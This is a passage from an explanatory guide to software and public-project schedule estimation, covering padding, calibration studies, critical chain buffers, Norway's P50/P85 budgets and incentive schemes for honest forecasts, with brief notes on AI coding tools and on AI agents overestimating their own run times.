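The uplift grows each time, and the approved schedule stays eight months too short. This reverses Goldratt's cycle of padding and cutting, because here staff cut the estimates and managers pad them. Cantarelli and colleagues mention the counterargument that understating an estimate works only once, because the understated project then joins the reference class. The table shows why this may not correct the forecasts if promoters keep adjusting their estimates.

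Uplifts can also encourage spending. If a project has a generous budget, people may add features until they have used it up, and the forecast then looks accurate because they spent up to it. Cantarelli and colleagues worry that a politically acceptable compromise uplift of perhaps 20 percent would be too small to cover the likely overrun but large enough to invite extra work.

Park's results suggest that promoters in Britain did not fully cancel the uplift and that project teams did not always spend the extra money. If promoters had fully cancelled it, the average overrun should have gone back towards 38 percent. If teams had always spent the money, few projects would have finished well under budget, but half cost at least 4.8 percent less than planned. Both reactions could still have happened to a smaller extent. Costs may also differ from schedules, because a public body can return money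 it saves, while a team that finishes a task early may lose the time if the next team is not ready.

### When past durations stop being a guide

A reference class also misleads if people no longer work the way they did on past projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's AI model Claude. Ten programmers each translating 500 lines a day would have needed 107 working days, so a forecast based on translations done by hand would have been far too long. But Sumner's project can't replace that reference class by itself, because a single striking success doesn't show how much such projects vary.

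Planners also cannot safely guess how much time new AI tools will save. In 2025, METR, a research organisation, had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent. They took 19 percent longer instead, yet afterwards still believed they had saved 20 percent. In February 2026, METR reported that newer data pointed to savings of 18 percent for developers returning from the first trial and 4 percent for new recruits. Both ranges of uncertainty included no saving, but some developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the true savings were probably larger. Because the best estimate changed from a loss to a gain in about a year, a planner should build the reference class from recent tasks done with current tools, even if that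 leaves few tasks and a wide forecast range.

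## How well do people judge schedule uncertainty, and what improves it?

Planners often ask how sure someone is of finishing by a given date, or ask for the shortest and longest times the work might take. Without records, any P80 date or contingency depends on these judgments. They are usually much less reliable than people claim, and most methods for improving them help only partly.

### Measuring calibration

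Researchers test judgments of schedule uncertainty by measuring the hit rate. When people give a finish date for each task, the hit rate is the share of tasks they finish by that date. When they give a range for each task's duration, it is the share of tasks whose actual duration falls within the range. People are well calibrated if their hit rate matches their stated confidence, and overconfident if it is lower.

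Suppose that for each of 20 tasks, a developer gives three dates that she is 50, 80 and 90 percent sure of meeting.

| Stated confidence | Dates met | Hit rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 of 20 | 35% | 15 points |
| 80% | 11 of 20 | 55% | 25 points |
| 90% | 13 of 20 | 65% | 25 points |

If she were well calibrated, she would meet 18 of the 90 percent dates on average, and would meet 13 or fewer by chance only about once in 400 times. The test is weaker with ten tasks, because a well-calibrated person would meet seven or fewer of the 90 percent dates about 7 percent of the time.

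Ranges also need a check on their width, because a range of one day to ten years would always contain the actual duration but be useless for planning. The usual measure is the maximum minus the minimum, divided by the most likely value. For the 10-day task, an accurate 80 percent range runs from 5.3 to 19.0 days, a width of about 1.8.

Students in a study that Buehler and colleagues reported in 2002 did much worse than this developer. They gave dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 percent sure they would finish a project. Only 13 percent finished by their 50 percent date, 19 percent by their 75 percent date and 45 percent by their 99 percent date.

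### How professionals' ranges turn out

Software professionals do little better when estimating hours of work. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken compared the ranges people gave for project activities with the hours they later logged. They also asked 20 professionals to estimate a finished project that was new to them. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg tested 13 experienced professionals on a series of small tasks. The table also includes an earlier study of student programmers by Connolly and Dean.

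| Who gave the ranges | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Student programmers, small tasks | 98% | 60% |
| 13 student projects, 195 activities | 90% | 62% |
| 3 industrial projects, 49 activities | "very unlikely" to fall outside | 21%, 33% and 44% |
| 13 professionals, 5 tasks each | 90% | 68% |
| 20 professionals, one whole project | 90% | 10% |

The last row is a rough measure because it depends on a single project, which took about 2,400 hours. But the project's leader recalled no exceptional problems, and all 20 people gave a most likely figure below 2,400 hours. The shortfall also occurs outside software. According to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008), people's 90 percent ranges typically contain the true value about half the time.

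Widening the ranges enough to fix this would make them look absurd to most managers. In one of the industrial projects, the average width was 0.35, and it would have had to be about 3.0 to include nine in ten of the actual figures. Wide ranges also didn't reliably mark uncertain tasks, since estimates with wide ranges were about as accurate as those with narrow ones.

Hit rates are poor partly because people seem to ignore the confidence level. Jørgensen, in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, paid 62 developers to estimate a system that recommends running shoes. He asked half for an 80 percent range and half for a 98 percent range. The typical widths were 0.40 and 0.44, although records from two sets of finished work suggest the second should have been about 2.5 times the first. In a similar experiment, 105 students gave ranges no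 wider at 99 percent than at 50 percent. Each person saw only one confidence level, and people might well have given different ranges if asked for both. But a planner who receives one range cannot assume that its percentage influenced the numbers.

People also have a social reason to keep ranges narrow. Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 professionals the records of two imaginary developers who were both "90 percent sure" of five estimates. One gave narrow ranges that contained the actual effort three times, and the other gave wide ranges that contained it four times. Thirty-five of the 37 preferred the first developer, and 29 thought that developer knew more about the work. A developer told the researchers that a very wide range would look like "a total lack of competence". Jørgensen later found that professionals still saw narrow ranges as a sign of competence even when they knew that the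 actual effort had fallen outside them.

### What recalling the past does

In the computer tutorial study, recalling past assignments removed the bias only when students linked them to the present task. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a similar case in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*. Canadians expecting a tax refund said they usually finished their forms about two weeks before the due date. They predicted that this year they would finish about a month early, but they finished about two weeks early as usual.

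Jørgensen and Moløkken tried the same idea on ranges. Nineteen teams at a Norwegian company estimated a web system, and nine of them first wrote down how often similar projects had overrun, and by how much. These are the average ranges, as percentages of each team's most likely figure:

| | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No recall (10 teams) | 71% | 150% |
| Recalled past overruns (9 teams) | 88% | 146% |

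The teams that looked back at similar projects raised their minimum estimate, presumably because they remembered hardly any that had taken much less time than estimated. They did not change their maximum. They remembered about a third of similar projects overrunning by at least 50 percent, yet their average maximum allowed for an overrun of only 46 percent. One team remembered 80 percent of projects overrunning by at least a quarter and still set its maximum at 20 percent over. Looking back therefore narrowed the ranges, when the maximum needed to be higher. A planner can avoid this by having the team calculate the maximum from the overruns it remembers instead of judging it afterwards.

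### Planning in more detail, or backwards

Planning in more detail can make predictions worse. In another study by Buehler and colleagues, people who described exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Those who predicted only a finish date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

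Breaking a task into parts has mixed effects. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that people predict a longer total when they divide software tasks into subtasks, probably because the list reminds them of work they would otherwise forget. That helps when the original figure was too low. But a list can also leave things out, and adding up the most likely time for each part gives too short a total. Among the 20 professionals who estimated the finished project, the developers made the most detailed breakdowns and gave the lowest figures, averaging 665 hours. The engagement managers, who deal with contracts and customers, averaged 1,487. Some of this difference may come from their roles rather than the method, since the researchers did not assign methods at random.

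Planning backwards means starting from the finished work and asking what must happen just before it, then before that. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) compared this with forward planning in four experiments. Backward planners predicted later finishes in all four, and their predictions were less biased in the one experiment that tracked when people finished. The researchers think that working in this order draws attention to obstacles and interruptions. The method takes little effort and seems to help, but it mainly shifts the average prediction, so planners still need to estimate a range.

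### Asking other people

Discussion helped the 20 professionals who estimated the finished project. Working alone, two of them gave a 90 percent range that included the actual 2,400 hours. After discussion in teams of four, two of the five teams did. The teams' ranges were no wider, but they did better because their most likely estimates were higher, averaging 1,548 hours against 1,088 for individuals. Five teams and one project are very little evidence, and discussion can also make estimates worse. Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) found that students planning a group project became more optimistic after talking about it, because they focused on how they would succeed. Discussion may help more when team members see different parts of the job than when they share the same plan.

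An outsider is usually more pessimistic than the person doing the work, but not always more accurate. In the computer tutorial study, outsiders who saw the students' plans were too pessimistic by about as much as the students were too optimistic, so the average of the two predictions, 6.75 days, was almost exactly right. That may be a coincidence, and an accurate average does not mean the forecasts for each student were accurate. But if one person tends to guess low and the other high, it is reasonable to take a figure between them.

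### Feedback and practice

Weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races are unusually well calibrated. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that they all make many similar predictions and quickly find out whether they were right. Software professionals seldom do. Among more than 100 projects in six organisations, the researchers found only three that had both given ranges for their activities and logged the actual hours in a comparable form.

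Prompt feedback slowly improves people's judgment of uncertainty. In an experiment described by Jørgensen and Moløkken, 12 professionals estimated the effort for 30 completed maintenance tasks, giving ranges that were meant to contain the actual effort 90 percent of the time. They learned the actual effort after each task. Their ranges contained it 64 percent of the time over the first ten tasks, 70 percent over the next ten and 81 percent over the last ten. Few people at work get to estimate 30 similar tasks in quick succession.

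Some people do not learn to judge uncertainty even when they see the result after each task. In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen had five student developers estimate and write a series of small programs, with feedback after each one. The students also judged how likely the actual effort was to fall within 10 percent of each estimate. Over the first five programs, they gave this a 50 percent chance on average, but it happened 16 percent of the time. Over the last five, they gave it 43 percent, and it happened 8 percent of the time. Three of the five showed signs of learning, and those three used an explicit rule, such as comparing their confidence with how often they had been right before. The other two relied mostly on intuition. Five people are too few to settle whether such a rule helps, but it is easy to try.

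Reviewing past estimates in a meeting seems to do little. In Jørgensen and Gruschke's *The Impact of Lessons-Learned Sessions on Effort Estimation and Uncertainty Assessments*, 20 professionals estimated and completed the same five tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, spent at least 30 minutes after each task analysing how their estimates had gone. Their later estimates and judgments of uncertainty were no better than the others'. In a follow-up with about 80 professionals, feedback on other people's estimates made people more realistic than the same feedback on their own. Perhaps people find it easier to explain away their own misses, as the students did with their late projects.

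### How the question is put

People give more optimistic estimates when asked how much they can do in a short time than when asked how long the work will take. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked students how many pages of a book they could read. The students predicted four pages in five minutes, or 0.8 a minute, but only ten in 30 minutes, or 0.3 a minute. Software professionals thought they could complete about 20 percent of a project in 20 hours but only 50 percent in 100 hours, which implies working twice as fast in the shorter period.

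A manager who wants a realistic answer should therefore usually specify the work and ask how long it will take. Asking how much the team can finish in a given time can still work if the team answers from its records. Agile teams often plan next week's work from how much they finished in previous weeks, and these forecasts seem to be fairly accurate.

Judgments of uncertainty also improve if the manager sets the range and asks for the probability. Instead of requesting a 90 percent range, she can ask, "How likely is it that this will take between half and twice your estimate?" Jørgensen and colleagues report an experiment in which this removed the overconfidence, but Gruschke and Jørgensen's five student developers remained somewhat overconfident. For a range of half to twice the estimate, they were 96 percent sure and right about 90 percent of the time, but for the range within 10 percent,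 they were far too sure. The question works best with a wide range. Developers may also answer it more candidly, because the professionals who rejected wide ranges were much less bothered by low stated confidence.

A planner without records can use a fixed range around the estimate. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory recommended a range from half to twice the estimate after the requirements are specified, narrowing to within 10 percent after programming. If the 20 professionals who estimated the 2,400-hour project had used half to twice their own estimates, about eight of their ranges would have included the result, instead of the two that did.

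### Building a range from past errors

Someone with a record of past estimates does not have to judge the uncertainty at all. Jørgensen and Sjøberg's method assumes that the errors on the next task will resemble those on similar finished tasks. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Collect finished tasks with about the same uncertainty as the new one, such as tasks of similar size estimated by the same person.
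2. Divide the actual time for each task by its estimate.
3. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the ratios that give the desired chance of success.
5. Multiply the new estimate by them.

Suppose a developer's last ten ratios, in order, are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.8. If the next task is like the others, its ratio has an equal chance of landing in any of 11 places: below the smallest, in one of the nine gaps, or above the largest. The chance that it falls below the ninth ratio is therefore 9 in 11, or 82 percent. For a new estimate of 8 days, the record gives these forecasts:

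| Place in the sorted list | Ratio | Forecast | Chance of finishing within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.8 | 6.4 days | 9% |
| Midway between fifth and sixth | 1.25 | 10 days | 50% |
| Ninth | 2.0 | 16 days | 82% |
| Largest | 2.8 | 22.4 days | 91% |

With ten ratios, the full range of 6.4 to 22.4 days has an 82 percent chance of containing the result. A 90 percent range requires at least 19 ratios.

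Jørgensen and Sjøberg measure errors slightly differently, so that taking three times as long as estimated counts the same as taking a third as long, but the sorted order and the resulting range are the same. They tested the method on 145 software tasks, building each task's range from a record that excluded that task. The 60 percent ranges included the actual effort 58 percent of the time, and the 90 percent ranges included it 85 percent of the time. For the 13 professionals, ranges built from their own past errors included the actual effort 82 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the ranges they judged themselves. The method could not have done much better than 82 percent, because each range used only five to nine past errors.

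The calculated ranges were also more than twice as wide as the judged ones, 2.8 against 1.3. When the researchers narrowed the calculated ranges until they were right as often as the judged ones, 68 percent of the time, they were still somewhat wider, at 1.7. The professionals evidently knew something about individual tasks that their records did not include. Their judgment was useful for telling tasks apart but poor at setting the overall width of the ranges.

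In 2007 the programmer Joel Spolsky described a similar method for whole projects, called evidence-based scheduling. For each remaining task, his company's software picks one of the developer's past ratios at random and uses it to correct the estimate. It then adds up the corrected estimates, and repeats this 100 times. The spread of totals gives a chance of finishing by each date. For ten tasks estimated at 8 days each, or 80 days in all, the ratios above give an average total of 114 days, and nine in ten totals are below about 134. Because the software picks each ratio separately, it assumes that delays in different tasks are unrelated. If one cause can delay several tasks, 134 days is too low.

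### When the padding is stable and when it shifts

A record of past estimates and actual times corrects for padding without anyone having to admit to it, as long as the padding stays the same. If the developer has always added half to her estimates, the padding has lowered her past ratios of actual to estimated time by a third, which cancels the padding in her new estimate. The forecast goes wrong when she changes her habit. The table uses the median ratio and a task she privately expects to take 8 days.

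| Past estimates | New estimate | Median ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpadded | 8 days, unpadded | 1.25 | 10 days |
| Padded by half | 12 days, padded by half | 0.83 | 10 days |
| Padded by half | 8 days, unpadded | 0.83 | 6.7 days |
| Unpadded | 12 days, padded by half | 1.25 | 15 days |

In the third row, a developer who starts giving candid estimates has only about a 12 percent chance of meeting her forecast. The planner cannot detect the change from the new estimate alone. The ratios vary so much that it takes about six finished tasks to distinguish a shift of this size from luck. The planner can then drop the older ratios, but the shorter record makes the range less certain. Padding that varies from task to task in a steady pattern does less harm, because it only widens the range.

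If the estimator has a good reason to expect a change, the planner can adjust for it. For example, if the new estimate is free of the old bias, Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest shifting the past errors so that their average is zero. The planner needs evidence of the change, since people tend to believe that this time will be different.

A record also can't show how long the work needed to take. Someone who hides early finishes will have many ratios of exactly 1.0, and the forecast will be accurate as long as the hiding continues. A planner who takes those ratios as proof of good estimating will miss the padding.

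### AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, tend to overestimate how long they will take, whereas people tend to underestimate. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to forecast their run times on 222 tasks, then timed separate runs with no limit. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were too high, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, depending on the agent. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but their median run times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes. In an earlier test, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that two leading models overestimated by a factor of about four to six, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds, though two smaller models tended to guess too low. One likely reason is that models learn about durations from text about human work,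 not from their own run times. GPT-5.6 Sol, the least accurate agent in *AgentTime*, overestimated by a factor of about three on both short and long tasks, so a record of its past runs could correct most of that bias. The correction would need recalculating whenever the model or the speed of its hardware changed.

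## What can an organisation do about hidden padding?

A record of past estimates can correct for consistent padding, but it leaves people with the same reasons to pad. Some organisations try to change those reasons by moving the safety margin out of individual tasks and holding it openly at a higher level of management, or by paying people more for an honest forecast than for a padded one.

### Critical chain scheduling

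Goldratt's remedy is critical chain scheduling. The critical chain is the longest sequence of tasks in a project in which each task must wait for the one before it, either for its result or for a person both tasks need. Planners cut each task estimate to roughly the task's median duration and put part of the time they removed into a project buffer at the end of the chain. They add smaller feeding buffers where side paths join the chain. Tasks on the chain have no due dates. Each person gets advance warning and starts as soon as the previous person finishes.

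*Five behaviors that can reduce schedule risk* (Filiatrault and Peterson, 2000) describes the usual method as halving each estimate and adding about a quarter of the original to the buffer. For the ten-task chain with P90 estimates, this turns 190 days into 142.5, made up of 95 days of work and 47.5 days of buffer. If the tasks are independent and nobody wastes time, the chain has about a 93 percent chance of finishing by then. The 190-day plan had only a 35 percent chance if people used up the full allowance for every task. Shorter estimates leave less time to use up, so even if every task still took at least its new 9.5 days, the chain would have about an 85 percent chance of finishing within 142.5 days.

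Managers watch the buffer instead of task dates. Suppose five of the ten tasks are finished, for which the plan allowed 47.5 days. If it is day 66, the project has used 18.5 days of buffer, or 39 percent, and still has about a 92 percent chance of meeting its date. If it is day 80, it has used 68 percent of the buffer and the chance is about 70 percent, so the manager should act. Some use of the buffer is normal, because these tasks take 11.3 days on average, so ten of them will together exceed their 9.5-day estimates by about 18 days.

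*Buffering against risk* (Patrick, 2001), a consultant's account of the method, recommends comparing the remaining buffer with the buffer that the remaining work needs. To estimate the remaining work, managers ask people how many days they still need rather than what percentage they have completed. Patrick adds that when enough buffer remains, managers can decide to do nothing, which avoids disrupting the project over ordinary variation.

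### How large should the buffer be?

Planners can also calculate the buffer from two estimates for each task, a safe one, $S$, and a shorter one, $A$:

$$\text{buffer} = \sqrt{(S_1 - A_1)^2 + (S_2 - A_2)^2 + \cdots + (S_n - A_n)^2}$$

If the safe estimates are P90s and the short ones are medians, the ten-task chain gets 100 days of work and a 28.5-day buffer, and has about an 80 percent chance of finishing within the total of 128.5 days. In *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling*, Herroelen and Leus (2000) prefer this method to halving because the halving rule makes the buffer grow in proportion to the chain. Under that rule, a two-year project could get a one-year buffer, and the company might lose the contract to a faster bidder. Herroelen and Leus also advise using means instead of medians as the short estimates.

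The next table compares the methods on chains of 10 and 40 tasks. The last column assumes that tasks tend to run late together, with the correlation of 0.33 used earlier.

| Method | Tasks | Plan in days | Chance if tasks are independent | Chance if tasks are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve P90s, then add half back | 10 | 142.5 | 93% | 81% |
| Medians plus square-root buffer | 10 | 128.5 | 80% | 71% |
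| Means plus square-root buffer | 10 | 137.5 | 89% | 78% |
| Halve P90s, then add half back | 40 | 570 | 99.7% | 82% |
| Medians plus square-root buffer | 40 | 457 | 55% | 57% |
| Means plus square-root buffer | 40 | 502 | 89% | 69% |

The method that starts from medians works badly on long chains. The medians of forty tasks add up to 400 days, but the work takes 453 days on average, so the difference uses up nearly all of the 57-day buffer.

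Herroelen and Leus tested the buffer rules by simulating 110 standard test projects of 7 to 50 tasks. They found that the halving rule could make the buffer far too large, and that the square-root method's advantage grew with project size. But they drew each task's duration independently, so no single cause could delay many tasks at once. If one can, the halving rule's large buffer is about right and the square-root buffer is too small, as the last column shows.

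Goldratt rejected such calculations. *CCPM estimates and buffers* (Vinson, 2004) quotes him arguing that nobody knows the distribution of a task's duration and people can't distinguish a task's real variability from the effects of a chaotic workplace. He advised halving estimates at first and cutting them by less as people learned to give tighter ones.

Halving makes sense only if the estimates are as cautious as Goldratt assumed. If the ten people had given median estimates, his method would produce 50 days of work and 25 of buffer, and the chain would have about a 1 percent chance of finishing in 75 days. Trietsch and Baker's field data do not support Goldratt's assumption, so a company should check its own records before halving its estimates.

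### Will people double their estimates?

If people know that managers will halve their estimates, they can double them first. Electronic Design's *Drastic Stretch Goals Can Do More Harm Than Good* describes an engineer who submitted a six-month schedule. His manager gave him three months, saying that engineers always pad. The project took six. The engineer's next estimate was twelve months, which the manager cut to six. If everyone on the ten-task chain doubled their P90s, the critical chain recipe would produce a plan of 285 days, 50% longer than the padded plan it replaced.

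Advocates of critical chain scheduling have a partial answer. People pad because they expect blame for missing a date, and the method gives them no task dates to miss. Filiatrault and Peterson warn that this works only if managers accept that as many as half the tasks will exceed their estimates. If managers punish people for overruns, staff will lose motivation and the project may end up worse off than if nothing had changed. Filiatrault and Peterson also note that some tasks, such as waiting for concrete to cure, take a fixed time that nobody should halve.

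Lechler, Ronen and Stohr (2005) report in *Critical Chain: A New Project Management Paradigm or Old Wine in New Bottles?* that companies they knew of had behavioural problems after sharply cutting estimates. In some of their case studies, tracking many buffers was also complex and slow, and they wondered whether watching only the project buffer might be enough.

Padding can also move from the original estimates into reports of remaining work. Grant and Gergely (2012), in *Critical chain project management*, summarise an objection by Raz, Barnes and Dvir. Managers judge the buffer by asking people how many days they still need, and nothing makes people answer more candidly than they did in the original estimate. Someone who expects to need three more days can say six, and the buffer will look emptier than it is.

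Pinto doubts that most companies can meet the method's other conditions. People must finish one task before starting another, but a manager who asked for a team working only on her project would probably be laughed at. He also argues that people start slowly partly because they are learning how to do the work, which takes time even if managers shorten the estimate. Finally, he thinks the method assumes a motivated team and capable leaders, and that training leaders might help more than a new scheduling technique.

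### Does critical chain work on real projects?

Many of the reported successes come from consultants and companies that adopted the method. Grant and Gergely searched for independent research and found 38 peer-reviewed articles published between 1997 and 2009. Only two described the method's use in a real organisation in reasonable detail.

The first was a US Air Force centre in Georgia that overhauls C-5 transport aircraft. Its planners halved the total estimated time, put half of the time they had cut into a project buffer, and added feeding buffers to 120 side paths. The centre then took on more work and earned more revenue. The second was a power plant at an Italian refinery, where managers calculated the buffers from the risk along each chain. Their maintenance shutdown had shorter tasks and more reliable dates than a similar, conventionally planned one the year before.

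Each case compares one organisation before and after the change, so other improvements could explain the results. Both also concern maintenance, where crews repeat similar work. Grant and Gergely question whether the method suits software or product design, where teams share tasks and new tasks keep appearing.

More recent research has not filled the gap. *Systematic Review on the Use of CCPM in Project Management* (2025) covers 62 studies published since 2014, of which 41 were models or simulations, 13 were case studies, and none was classified as a controlled experiment. Many of the reported savings are differences between two plans. In one construction case, for example, the critical chain plan took 379 days instead of 432, if the project used none of its buffer. Halving every estimate will always shorten the plan, so this doesn't show that the work went faster. Another construction company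 finished a project in 151 days, compared with 187 in a conventional plan, but that plan may have been padded.

Simulations of critical chain scheduling give mixed results. In some, it saved considerable time. Cohen, Mandelbaum and Shtub simulated several projects sharing the same staff and found that other control rules did as well as watching buffers, and sometimes better. In one simulation in the 2025 review, buffers gave much less protection in complex networks, and many projects missed their deadlines. In another, people could usefully work on two tasks at once when staff were scarce, but working on more than two did harm. Simulations can't test the method's central claim, because the researchers decide in advance how the simulated workers respond to shorter estimates.

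Pooling safety margins is better supported than the claims about behaviour. A team can put one visible buffer at the end of its chain of tasks without halving anyone's estimate or banning multitasking.

### Contingency held at two levels

Organisations can also divide the contingency between levels of management. The team works to a P50, while a senior manager promises the customer something like a P85 and controls the difference. For the ten-task chain with independent tasks, the team's target would be 112 days and the promise 133, leaving the senior manager a reserve of 21 days. The Brazilian team leaders described earlier also kept a reserve that their developers could not use, but they hid it from customers too.

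Norway does this with the budgets of large public projects. *The State project model* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2025) covers digitalisation projects above 300 million kroner and most other state projects above 1 billion. Outside consultants review each project twice, once before the government chooses a concept and again before parliament approves the money. At the second review, the project has two budgets. The agency doing the work should deliver it for the target budget, normally the P50. Parliament sets the upper limit, normally the P85 minus the value of a reduction list. This is a ranked list of features the project could drop, with the money and time each would save.

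Suppose a project has a P50 of 900 million kroner, a P85 of 1,100 million, and 50 million of possible cuts. The agency gets a target of 900 million and parliament approves 1,050 million. If the agency needs 950 million, it exceeds its target but stays within the approved budget.

Researchers at the Concept programme in Trondheim, which the Ministry of Finance funds, compare these budgets with final costs. Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, reports that 94 projects cost on average 4.4 percent more than the P50 target and 4.8 percent less than the approved budget. Volden (2025), in *Nytt fra Concept-programmet*, gives results for 111 projects:

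| | If every budget were accurate | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Projects above the P50 target | 50% | 58% |
| Projects above the approved budget | Slightly over 15% | 27% |

Chance could explain the first difference, but probably not the second. The approved budget is a little below the P85 because of the reduction list, so slightly more than 15 percent of projects should exceed it. The 27 percent that did suggests that planners still underestimate how badly projects can go. Volden adds that results have been getting worse. Even so, Welde (2025), in *In search of success*, considers the record a significant improvement on 25 years ago and says large overruns are rare.

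The reserve does not seem to have encouraged agencies to spend up to the approved limit, since 41 percent of the projects in Klakegg's sample cost less than even the P50 target. Nor did agencies pad the P50 enough to make it easy to meet, since most projects exceeded it.

The two budgets may not account for all of the improvement. Norway's road administration started using probability-based cost estimates in the mid-1990s, before the reviews began in 2000. Welde and Klakegg (2024) credit better estimating and outside review together in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, but their data can't easily separate the two.

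The budgets also come late in planning. *Norwegian state project model* describes how costs rise during early planning, before parliament sees a figure. Since 2017, the government has therefore set a P50 target when it chooses a concept, and planners must log every later change, who decided it and why.

Norwegian projects do less well on time than on cost. According to Volden, about half finish late. The average delay is ten months but the median is only two, partly because defence projects have very long delays. The ministry requires planners to describe the uncertainty in the timetable, but the P50 and P85 levels apply only to money. Roughly half of projects would miss a P50 finish date too. An organisation that wants dependable dates would have to set separate levels for the schedule.

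Visible contingency is easy to cut, which is one reason people hide it. A director who sees 21 spare days may remove them. In Norway, outside reviewers check the risk analysis behind both budgets, so a minister who wants to remove the reserve has to dispute an analysis that people outside the agency have checked. Within a company, a planner can get some of the same protection by listing the risks the reserve covers, with a probability and a likely delay for each.

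### Paying for an honest forecast

Soviet planners also had a padding problem. Factory managers understated their capacity because those who admitted they could produce more received higher targets. The economist Martin Weitzman's 1976 paper *The New Soviet Incentive Model* analysed a bonus formula that the planners had introduced to fix this. The planners proposed a tentative target, the manager replied with his own, and the bonus depended on both the manager's target and the actual output.

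The same formula works for durations. Let $T$ be the manager's tentative figure in days, $F$ the worker's forecast, $A$ the actual duration and $B$ a basic bonus:

$$\text{bonus} = B + \beta(T - F) + \begin{cases} \alpha(F - A) & \text{if the work finishes by the forecast} \\ -\gamma(A - F) & \text{if it finishes later} \end{cases}$$

The three rates must satisfy $0 < \alpha < \beta < \gamma$. Suppose the basic bonus is €500, the tentative figure is 15 days, and the rates are €10, €20 and €30 a day. A worker who knows the task will take 10 days earns most by forecasting 10. Each day of padding costs her €20 for the longer forecast and earns back only €10 for finishing early. Each day she cuts from the forecast below 10 earns her €20 for the shorter forecast but costs her €30 for finishing late.

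Most workers are less certain. The next table shows the average bonus for the 10-day task, whose duration varies, under two penalties for lateness.

| Forecast in days | Bonus if the task takes exactly 10 days | Average bonus if the duration varies | Same, with a €60 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | €580 | €527 | €406 |
| 10 | €600 | €530 | €445 |
| 12 | €580 | €527 | €468 |
| 15 | €550 | €514 | €479 |
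| 19 | €510 | €486 | €469 |

With a €30 penalty, the best forecast is the median. With a €60 penalty, it is the P80, or about 15 days. In general, the forecast that pays best has this chance of being met:

$$\frac{\gamma - \beta}{\gamma - \alpha}$$

A manager can therefore choose the rates to get the percentile she wants. Whatever the forecast, finishing a day earlier earns at least €10 more, so the worker also has a reason to report early finishes.

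The incentive is weak near the best forecast. With the €30 penalty, forecasting 12 days instead of 10 costs the worker only €3 on average, and she may accept that loss to reduce the risk of a large deduction.

### What experiments on budgetary slack found

Accounting researchers call this problem budgetary slack, the gap between the target people propose and what they expect to achieve. In 1988, William Waller tested a truth-inducing pay scheme like Weitzman's in the laboratory. It reduced slack among participants who were neutral about risk, but not among those who disliked it. This seriously limits the scheme, because people who dislike risk are the most likely to pad. In another 1988 experiment, Chee Chow, Jean Cooper and Waller found that the scheme's effect depended on whether participants knew more about their own abilities than their superior did.

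People do not always pad as much as they could. In *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, published in 2001, John Evans, Lynn Hannan and colleagues had participants report production costs to a company's headquarters and keep any money they did not need. Many gave up some of the money they could have made by lying, and they generally did not lie more when lying paid more. A company that treats everyone as a liar may therefore lose some honesty that it would have had without paying for it.

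The experiment closest to project work is by Lorko and colleagues, who found that people gave shorter estimates when they were paid for speed as well as accuracy. Weitzman's formula also rewards both.

All these experiments used short tasks that one person could do alone. On a project, someone can lose a bonus because a colleague was late, and workers can finish on time by doing poor work. Soviet planners could count output more easily than a manager can judge whether software is finished.

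### When this year's forecast sets next year's target

The formula works only if the tentative figure does not depend on the worker's past forecasts. Suppose the manager uses each forecast as the tentative figure for the next, similar task. A worker who always needs 10 days can forecast either 10 or 15.

| Task | Bonus for forecasting 10 days | Bonus for forecasting 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| First | €600 | €550 |
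| Second | €500 | €550 |
| Third | €500 | €550 |

After three tasks, the padder is ahead, and she gains another €50 on each later task. The honest worker earned her extra €50 once and then faced a tougher starting point. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because targets tighten after good results and rarely loosen. Weitzman analysed it in a separate 1980 paper.

If the manager bases the tentative figure on the last actual duration instead of the last forecast, the worker has a reason to hide early finishes, as Goldratt's followers describe. The manager can avoid both problems by basing the figure on other teams' results, or by promising not to change it for a fixed period. That promise is hard to keep when everyone can see that the figure is too generous.

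### What to do instead of a flat cut

A manager who suspects padding can ask the estimator how long the work should take if nothing unusual happens and how long it could take if things go badly. Filiatrault and Peterson suggest then asking what the difference covers. If the answer is "the supplier is often two weeks late", the manager can order earlier or find another supplier, which reduces the risk and so shortens the estimate. If the estimator cannot name any risk, the extra time may be habit. Either way, the manager can move the extra time into a shared reserve without accusing anyone of lying.

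The project manager should keep records of forecast and actual times and use them to correct the project's forecast. If she uses them to trim the next estimate of whoever finished early, people will stop reporting early finishes and the records will become useless.

A director who needs an earlier date than the forecast allows should also reduce the work. Norway's reduction list is a way to prepare for this: planners rank the possible cuts and estimate the savings before the project starts. If the director wants to take 20 percent off the 142.5-day plan for the ten-task chain and changes only the date, the team must do ten tasks in 114 days, and its chance of finishing on time falls from 93 to about 55 percent. If she also drops the two least important tasks, the same method gives a plan of exactly 114 days for the remaining eight, with about a 91 percent chance of finishing on time.
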